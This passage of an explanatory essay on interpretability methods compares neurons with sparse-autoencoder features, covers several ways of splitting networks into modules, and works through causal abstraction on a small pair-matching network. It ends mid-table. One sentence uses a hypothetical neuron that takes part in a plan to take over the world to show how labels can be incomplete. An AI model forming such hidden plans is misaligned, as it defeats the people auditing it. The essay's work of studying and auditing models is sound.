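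The sparsity penalty helps explain these compound features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the sum of the activations falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, and the reconstruction is equally good. Training will therefore favour "blue square" over "blue" and "square" if the dictionary is large enough, even though the extra features add no information.

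The completeness result is the stronger of the two. In the other, the parts explained only 55.47% of the variation in the large dictionary's directions, and the rest might include something specific to Einstein that doesn't break down further. Leask and colleagues also studied only two models and none of the largest dictionaries. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

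There may also be no single list of features to find. Suppose one later part of a network uses the whole Einstein direction to recall a date of birth, while another uses only the scientist part to choose a suitable adjective. The network uses both directions, but a dictionary that adds them together to rebuild the activation vector will count "scientist" twice. The concepts a network uses don't have to add up to its activations, as an SAE's features are meant to.

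### The return to neurons

By 2026, several groups had gone back to neurons, partly because neurons come with no dictionary size to choose. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the top k units as a circuit, and replaced everything else with its average activation. They scored the result with

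faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average value. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness, so the neuron circuits were as sparse as the SAE circuits. SAEs had done better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of an MLP block, which mixes its neurons together. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output. A better method for estimating each unit's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

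Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons in a Llama model that carry the intermediate step from a city to its state, as in the question about Dallas and Austin. Anthropic had found that step in Claude using learned features. Researchers can apparently reach the same account of a model's reasoning from different units, at least for a task this simple. But a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has only one meaning.

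Cammarata makes that further claim. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for superposition. For example, during training one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

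Cammarata also reconsiders the image networks in which researchers first described superposition. Some improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with no change to its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Across versions of this network spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, and the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This looks a lot like feature splitting, but the network's size determines how finely neurons divide concepts, whereas the researcher determines how finely an SAE does. Neurons therefore have an advantage if we want to describe a particular agent without adding our own choices.

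In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. GPT-2 XL, the older model from OpenAI's 2023 project, allows a closer one. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. A sample of that size is accurate to within about four percentage points, so chance can't account for much of the increase. The increase could come from better tools or from a looser idea of what counts as one meaning.

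Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed tests on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. An interpreter might therefore be able to ignore most neurons most of the time.

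This result depends on the model and on how we count. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each one needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear label, a person can't read that many for every token.

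### When does a neuron have one meaning?

The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 has stayed the same for more than a decade, but its label has changed. In 2020, a paper that Cammarata co-wrote described it as responding to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now says that it detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. The two labels lead to different predictions about which other images will activate the neuron.

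| Image | Should activate it if it detects cats and cars | Should activate it if it detects pointed shapes | Activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Front of a car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corner of a pool table | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nose of a bullet train | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snail's shell | No | No | No |

The pool table and the train favour the new label. In an essay quoted by thezvi, Cammarata concludes that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". But the old label wasn't simply wrong. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Researchers went from two concepts to one while the neuron and its weights stayed the same, so choosing the neuron as the unit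 did not settle how to label it.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is a co-author of Leask and colleagues' paper, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. We can find something in common between almost any two things if we try hard enough, so with a vague enough label every neuron will have one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what we count as one thing and on how many of the weaker activations we include. For instance, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks little in interpretability depends on the exact number, and that it matters more why things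 share a neuron.

We could instead ask whether a label makes good predictions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neurons' activity from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neurons off. These tests rule out descriptions that are too vague to predict anything, but a description that lists unrelated concepts could still pass. For example, they describe one neuron that usually responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. "Colorado or tornadoes" might predict its activity very well and still name two concepts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that most have one role or one dominant role.

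Another approach is to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron has a single function when judged by its output, even though it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

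That is a stricter test than looking for a common theme, and it gives some support to Cammarata. But it checks whether a neuron adds unrelated concepts *at the same time*, so a neuron could pass even if it adds unrelated concepts at different times.

Nanda also worries that a neuron's label may be incomplete. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An interpreter who relied on the label "pointed shapes" would miss the plan, even though the label is accurate for the neuron by itself.

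### Which units do people understand best?

Most of these studies rely on AI models or on the researchers themselves to judge whether a unit makes sense. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) instead ran three online experiments with 481 participants to compare neurons with dictionary features from two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They measured interpretability by how well participants could recognise a common pattern in the images that activated a unit most strongly and then pick out that pattern in new images. Dictionary features did better in every experiment, and their advantage grew in deeper layers.

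The choice of unit also affected which network looked more interpretable. The researchers saw that ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when they compared dictionary features.

These findings conflict less with Cammarata's than they first seem to. Cammarata agrees that deep layers in older image networks can be messy, and blames their architecture. The participants also judged units at a glance, whereas Cammarata had looked at the cat-and-car images hundreds of times before noticing the V shape. An untrained viewer would probably have called that neuron incoherent. The findings favour learned features if we want units that an auditor can label quickly and reliably, but they are weaker evidence about which units the network itself uses.

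In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. A company that only needs to detect harmful text may do better with a trained direction, but neurons are useful when nobody has labelled examples.

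None of these units is likely to match a whole belief. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata likewise expects "deception" to break up into smaller parts. An interpreter with a clear label for every neuron would still have to work out which neurons belong together.

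## Grouping the units into modules

The simplest way to group neurons is by how strongly they connect to each other. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. They used a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, to divide the neurons into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

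This approach requires no assumptions about what the groups do, but it also gives little reason to think that each group does one thing. It can only find modules that are sets of neurons, so if a network uses the same neurons for two jobs, in different directions, clustering will miss both. Later methods look for modules among directions or among pieces of the weights.

### Splitting the activations

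Neuroscientists have a standard test for whether two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. If one injury impairs face recognition but not reading, and another impairs reading but not face recognition, the two abilities show a double dissociation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply this test to artificial networks. They take a layer's activation vector h, multiply it by a matrix Q, and cut the result into three blocks:

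z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The method starts with two functions, A and B, chosen in advance. Training then adjusts Q so that the first block contains what the network needs for A and the second block contains what it needs for B. The remainder, z_res, holds everything else.

The important choice is which transformations to allow for Q. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. A rotation turns the axes but keeps them perpendicular. A general invertible matrix can also stretch the space and tilt the axes towards each other. Saha and colleagues limit how much this matrix may distort the space. Each class includes the one before it. A layer with two neurons that store two quantities, a and b, shows the difference.

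| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Simplest matrix that separates a from b |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | Permutation (they are already separate) |
| a + b | a − b | Rotation by 45° |
| a + b | b | Invertible matrix that subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 |

In the last row, a lies along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1). These directions are 45° apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes fits both. With the tilted axes, setting a to zero and converting back to neurons gives (b, b), which is what the neurons would hold if a really were zero.

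To test a split, the researchers set one block to zero at every step while the network runs, convert back to ordinary activations, and measure accuracy on both tasks. Their score is

DDI = max(0, min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B)).

DDI stands for "double dissociation index". s_A is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing A's own block, c_A is the drop on A after removing B's block, and s_B and c_B are the same for B. Suppose removing A's block lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on A and 5 on B, while removing B's block lowers it by 50 on B and 10 on A. The DDI is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

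The clearest results come from small recurrent networks, which update a state of 256 neurons step by step. Saha and colleagues trained them on 11 tasks from neuroscience and compared two unrelated tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh neurons, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

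| How the blocks are formed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by which task makes them vary more | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has separate modules for these tasks, but they lie along directions that combine several neurons. Even a search for the best permutation reached only 0.08, so anyone who studied its neurons would conclude, as earlier researchers did, that it has no such modules. The small drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must come from the search, since every rotation is also an invertible matrix.

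Another set of tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and had to report one or the other depending on a signal. Permutations and rotations gave almost no separation. Invertible matrices reached 0.28 with blocks of 15 dimensions, and removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. The single direction that best predicts the motion evidence did so quite accurately, yet removing it lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. So a direction that predicts a variable well isn't necessarily the module the network uses to process it.

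A flexible enough matrix could make any network look modular. Saha and colleagues checked for this in several ways, and their method scored low where we would expect it to. On the motion and colour task, learned matrices scored 0.26 on average, while random matrices with the same amount of distortion scored 0.0009 and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the best settings.

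The evidence from larger models is weaker. For Swin-Base, an image-recognition model, the two functions were content (what a picture shows) and style (which painter's manner it imitates). The researchers looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. With a permutation, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible matrix. The corresponding ratio for content rose from 1.0 to 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the image models tested showed the same pattern, but no matrix separated style well in the ResNet family. In language models, the researchers separated grammatical structure from meaning in a similar way, and rotations did nearly as well as invertible matrices.

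The abstract describes these as results of ablation (removal), but for the image and language models the researchers measured only which neighbours each block retrieves. They did not remove the content block and check whether the model stopped recognising objects. This matters because, as the motion direction shows, a network can represent information cleanly in one place without depending on it there.

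Someone has to name the functions first, as with a direction for a chosen concept. To find modules for an agent's beliefs and goals, researchers would need many pairs of situations in which the beliefs change and the goals stay the same, and many in which the goals change and the beliefs stay the same. Any third kind of state would end up in the remainder.

### Splitting the weights

A network's activations hold information, and its weights determine what happens to that information. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights, and they don't name any functions in advance. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

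W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. If v is (1, −1) and u is (2, 0), the subcomponent responds to the difference between two inputs. Given the input (5, 2), it computes 5 − 2 = 3 and adds 3 × (2, 0) = (6, 0) to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A correction term accounts for any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

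We can write any matrix as such a sum in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues choose among them by requiring that only a few subcomponents matter on any given input, and that every set containing those few gives the original output. A helper network estimates each subcomponent's importance g, from 0 to 1, at each token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength. One with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, and the output should hardly change.

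The requirement has to cover every set of supposedly unimportant subcomponents because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some output and another subtracts 5. Removing only one shifts the output by 5, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly count both as unimportant. The stricter requirement also rules out a lookup table, in which a made-up component for each training text reproduces the right output for that text alone. Such a table could pass the weaker test perfectly while having nothing to do with how the network works, but it fails when components meant for other texts are also switched on.

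Nobody can test every combination of thousands of subcomponents, so training uses some random combinations and some adversarial ones. To find an adversarial combination, an algorithm starts from one combination, works out which small changes would make the output worse, makes them, and repeats. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances so that even these combinations don't degrade the output. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that matter on many inputs, since one simple matrix can sometimes contain two unrelated operations.

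The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 mattered at each token. When they ran the model with only the subcomponents that mattered, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents leave out much of what it learned.

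The division is also only partly robust. An adversarial search found sets of "unimportant" subcomponents whose removal wrecks the model's output. The KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a thorough search can add up harmless noise from many idle parts until it changes the answer. They haven't settled how much is enough.

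A single prediction shows how much it matters. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that produces this word, with and without adversarial search.

| | Found without adversarial search | Found with adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the set | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only that set | 0.895 | 1.000 |
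| Probability of "her" under adversarial removals | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also work for "The lady lost". But in the full model, other parts make other words more likely, and the six do nothing to counter them. The six are *sufficient* for the word, but an analyst who stopped there would be mistaken about how the model arrives at it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on circuits has this problem.

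### How the two kinds of module differ

A block of activations holds information at one layer. A subcomponent is an operation on information, and a group of subcomponents can span several layers. In the princess example, an activation-based method might find the direction that stands for "female", while the weight-based method finds the parts that move this information from one word to the next. When the researchers changed "princess" to "prince", 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappeared in the same positions, including the ones that respond to the verb, but the ones that carry "female" did not.

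The weight-based modules can also span several attention heads, which researchers often treat as separate modules. Attention heads move information between tokens, and several work side by side in each layer of a language model. Researchers would usually call one head in the small model a previous-token head, because it mostly attends to the previous token. That label describes the head well enough, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads of the same layer at once.

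The methods also differ in how finely they divide things. SAEs split their features further as the dictionary grows, and so do transcoders, related tools that imitate what an MLP block does to its input. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the result depends more on the network than on the analyst, although the analyst still sets the strength of each penalty.

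The researchers tried to edit the model by changing one subcomponent. Some subcomponents respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and the researchers changed what one of these writes so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had picked this task because it looked easy, and a conventional method trained on 947 examples made the same edit with fewer side effects. Still, they could tell from the subcomponent's description what to change.

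Most of these subcomponents are units rather than modules. Bushnaq and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that groups them into larger components, one of which responds to opening angle brackets and spans two layers. They seldom used it because single subcomponents were usually clear enough. The algorithm only groups subcomponents that tend to matter at the same token, so it would miss a module whose parts work together at different positions in the text, which is a serious gap for an agent whose plan forms over many words.

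### Does a network have to divide at all?

All of these methods divide any network we give them. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test that a network can fail. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. They make one component per class by keeping some of the network's neurons or channels and deleting the rest, without retraining the weights. They then combine the components' votes and predict the class with the highest score.

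Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree on difficult cases. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the voting components with the original on the 20% of inputs where the original's first choice beats its second by the least. To pass, a network must meet three conditions:

- The components disagree with the original on at most 10% of these inputs.
- No two components overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that either one uses.
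- Every component leaves out at least 30% of the network.

| Network | Task | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small (language) | 14 classes of encyclopaedia entry | 0.05 | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT-small (language) | 4 classes of news story | 0.21 | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34 (images) | 10 classes of photograph | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fail |
| DeiT-small (images) | 10 classes of photograph | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fail |

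The conditions are useful together. One standard method for deleting weights disagreed with the original network on only 1% of the difficult inputs, but its components overlapped by 0.99, so it had kept nearly the same network 14 times.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models of this type divide well and image models do not. One pass and one failure for the same language model are weak support for that conclusion. The pass is also less impressive than it looks, because the components overlap about as much as random ones would. Each component keeps half of the network, and two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of the neurons and use three-quarters between them, an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap in the successful case was close to that, at 0.36. With 14 components of this size, an average neuron belongs to seven of them. The network does contain smaller parts that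 can stand in for the whole, but they are far from separate modules in the everyday sense.

The failures don't show that the image models are indivisible either, because Lee and colleagues looked only for components made of whole neurons or channels, with one component per class. A network that doesn't divide into groups of neurons can still divide clearly along other directions, as the tanh networks do. It might also divide by something other than class, as Swin-Base seems to with content and style.

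### Units that are products

So far, each module has been a set, a block or a sum of units. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give evidence for a different kind of structure. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same to it. It needs some way to record which word is in which position. McCoy and colleagues call the word a filler and its position a role, and propose that networks represent the whole sentence as

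E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Here each f is a vector for a filler and each r is a vector for a role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "subject" is (3, 1), their product is a table with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The matrix W and the vector b turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the right size.

McCoy and colleagues fit this equation to a network's activations, then replaced the activations with the equation's output and let the network continue. They trained ten small recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters, and after this replacement each still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. They then tried GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With the best choice of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal, even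 with its representation of the problem replaced at every layer.

They could also edit one part at a time. To move "clever" from the object of a sentence to its subject, they subtracted the product of "clever" with its old role and added its product with the new one. The model then behaved as though it had read "The clever spy helped the poet" instead of "The spy helped the clever poet". Across 31 kinds of edit, it gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

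These products might still be separate units that the network memorised one by one, such as "clever-as-subject" and "clever-as-object". To check, the researchers fitted the equation without certain pairs, for example leaving out every list with C in third place, and then tested it on those pairs. If the network had memorised each pair separately, the fitted equation would place the letters correctly only by chance, which is one time in six with three unfamiliar pairs. It usually did much better, both for the small networks and for the way seven language models represent short lists and sentences. So at least some of the structure comes from combining parts.

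This changes what we should count. One experiment used 300 nouns and 12 positions. A dictionary with one feature per combination would need 3,600 features, while the equation needs 312 vectors, one for each noun and one for each position. An analyst could find all 3,600 features, confirm by experiment that each affects the model's behaviour, and still miss the simpler structure that generates them.

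The structure of a sentence is also spread out in this model, with no single place that holds it. When the researchers changed a filler, editing that word's own activations was nearly enough. But when they changed a role, they had to edit other words' activations too, or accuracy fell substantially.

The experimenters supplied the list of roles. A good fit shows that those roles include everything the network needs for the task, but it doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. For example, a scheme that counts positions from both ends of a list can reproduce one that counts only from the left, so it will fit a network that uses either scheme.

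The same idea could apply to an agent's attitudes. Suppose an agent represented "the house is on fire" as a filler, and "believed" or "wanted" as its role. Its beliefs and goals would then use the same vectors for content, and the role would mark which contents were believed, without a separate belief module. McCoy and colleagues' experiments don't test this, but we would miss it if we assumed that beliefs and goals had separate modules.

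### When two methods disagree

Two analysts could report different numbers of modules for the tanh network's two tasks and both be right about what they examined. The network has no set of neurons that serves one task without the other, but it has two sets of directions that each do. Failing to find modules of one kind is therefore not evidence about broader kinds. It is only moderate evidence that modules of that kind don't exist, because all of these searches can get stuck.

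Two divisions may also answer different questions. The direction that stands for "female" and the subcomponent that carries it to the next word are both real parts of the princess prediction, and an analyst can use both. The same is true of a coarse division and a finer one when each coarse module contains several of the finer modules.

The divisions conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention. The sets of 6 and 150 subcomponents do conflict, because only the smaller one implies that the other 144 are dispensable. Here the analyst should carry out the removals for which the two sets predict different results, including the most damaging ones an algorithm can find, and give little weight to how neat either set's explanation seems. Evidence from removing a module should also count for more than evidence from reading information out of it.

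If both divisions survive, the analyst should keep both and say which one each label belongs to. "The motion block in this layer, under an invertible matrix trained on these two tasks" is clumsy, but "the network's motion module" suggests there is only one.

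## Testing a proposed division by intervention

Before testing a division by intervention, we have to work out exactly what it predicts. Causal abstraction is a way to do this. We write down a simple model whose variables have our proposed labels, match each variable to a module of the network, and check that intervening on a module has the effect the model predicts for the matching intervention on its variable.

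### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes its main example from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two circles alongside two stars, and also for a circle and a square alongside a star and a moon. It is no for two circles alongside a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons have not.

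An obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results. If we write the four objects as A₁ to A₄, each with the value 0 or 1, the method becomes a causal model with three rules:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- C is 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0 (no).

Call this the pair-by-pair model. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0.

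A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If we set B₂ to 1 on this input, B₂ stops depending on A₃ and A₄, and C becomes 1. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its value from another run. We run the model on a source input, record a variable's value, and then set the variable to that value while running the model on a base input. With (0, 0, 1, 1) as the source, B₂ is 1, so copying it into the run on the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) also changes C to 1.

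Interchange interventions are convenient for neural networks because we can copy whatever activations the source input produced without knowing how the network encodes "the second pair matches".

### When a simple model describes a detailed one

Let L be the detailed model, such as a network with all its neurons, and let H be the simple one. We need two translations. The function τ turns a complete state of L into a complete state of H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

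τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. "Run" means the state that a model ends up in. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same state.

Requiring two models to match under intervention is much stricter than requiring them to give the same answers. Two models that give the same output for every input may still give different outputs when we change something between input and output.

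In constructive abstraction, the most common form, we build H by grouping the variables of L into non-overlapping sets. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that every such grouping combines three operations: leaving out some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate merged values with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at both crimson and scarlet, so a model of the bird can treat both as "red".

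### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that solves the pair-matching task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The first hidden layer compares the objects within each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer compares the pairs with each other:

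g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

If y is 0 the answer is yes, and if y is above 0 the answer is no.

| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
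| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The last two weights must be −0.99, not the 0.99 printed in some copies of the paper. With 0.99, the input in the bottom row would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer no. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs. The negative weights handle inputs other than 0 and 1. If one pair differs by 3 and the other by 5, both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes, but g₁ + g₂ is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 8 brings the output back to zero.

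We can now test a division that matches B₁ to units 1 and 2 of the first hidden layer and B₂ to units 3 and 4, and leaves out the second hidden layer. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal and 0 if they aren't.

Take (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source. Copying units 1 and 2 from the source changes the first hidden layer to (0, 1, 0, 0). The output is then 0.01, which means no. In the pair-by-pair model, the same intervention sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1, so C is 0, which also means no.

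The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of a base and a source. We can check them all at once because each pair of units can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The output is above zero when exactly one of the two pairs is (0, 0), as the model predicts. The network therefore gives the predicted answer in all 256 cases, an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. For the larger version, which handles three shapes instead of two digits, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks every case, including 531,441 that replace both modules at once.

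The guarantee covers only values that some input produces. Suppose we set units 1 and 2 both to 1. By our rule, the first pair then matches because the units are equal. But the next layer adds them, and if the second pair matches too, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". No input makes both units active, and the translation leaves that state undefined, so this isn't a counterexample. In a trained network, it is harder to tell which states no input can produce. Swapping part of a layer can combine activations that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem.

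### Grouping the same units another way

Suppose someone instead assigns B₁ to units 1 and 3 and B₂ to units 2 and 4. Units 1 and 3 are both 0 on the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), but the first pair is equal only in the first input, so no rule can recover B₁ from these two units. If we copy their values from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0) into a run on (0, 0, 0, 0), nothing changes, so the network still outputs yes, although the model predicts no.

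Over all 256 combinations, copying units 1 and 3 gives the predicted answer 146 times, an IIA of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Exchanging the labels doesn't help, and neither does pairing unit 1 with unit 4 and unit 2 with unit 3. Only one of the three ways to pair the four units fits the labels "first pair matches" and "second pair matches".

With different labels, however, units 1 and 3 do make a good module. Unit 1 is active when the first pair falls from 1 to 0, and unit 3 is active when the second pair does. Together they list which pairs fall, while units 2 and 4 list which pairs rise. A new high-level model can use these two lists as its variables. It counts a pair as different if the pair is on either list, and answers yes if both pairs are different or neither is.

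For example, when the base is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (0, 0, 1, 0), copying units 1 and 3 gives a first pair that rises and a second pair that falls. Both pairs are now different, so the new model predicts yes, which matches the network's output of 0. The prediction is correct in all 256 cases.

The network has two divisions with an IIA of 100%, and they group unit 1 with different partners and give its module different labels. The pair-by-pair model simplifies more, since each of its middle variables has two values and each list has four, but the two divisions score equally on the intervention test. The test can reject only a combination of a grouping and a set of labels, not the grouping alone.

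### Re-expressing the variables before grouping them

In that example, both analysts started from the same four units, but they could have started from different variables. A translation re-expresses a system's state in new variables without losing information, for example by replacing two activations with their sum and difference. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow an analyst to translate a system before grouping the new variables. They hold that a system implements a computation *only if* we can obtain the computation's causal model in this way.

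They illustrate translation with a circuit that solves the pair-matching task differently. It has two variables between input and output:

- D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches.
- D₂ is 1 if both pairs match or neither does.

The output copies D₂, so we could label D₂ "all in order so far". No variable in this circuit stands for "the second pair matches", but we can create one by combining D₁ and D₂, because the second pair matches exactly when the two are equal.

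| First pair matches (B₁ and D₁) | Second pair matches (B₂) | Verdict (D₂) |
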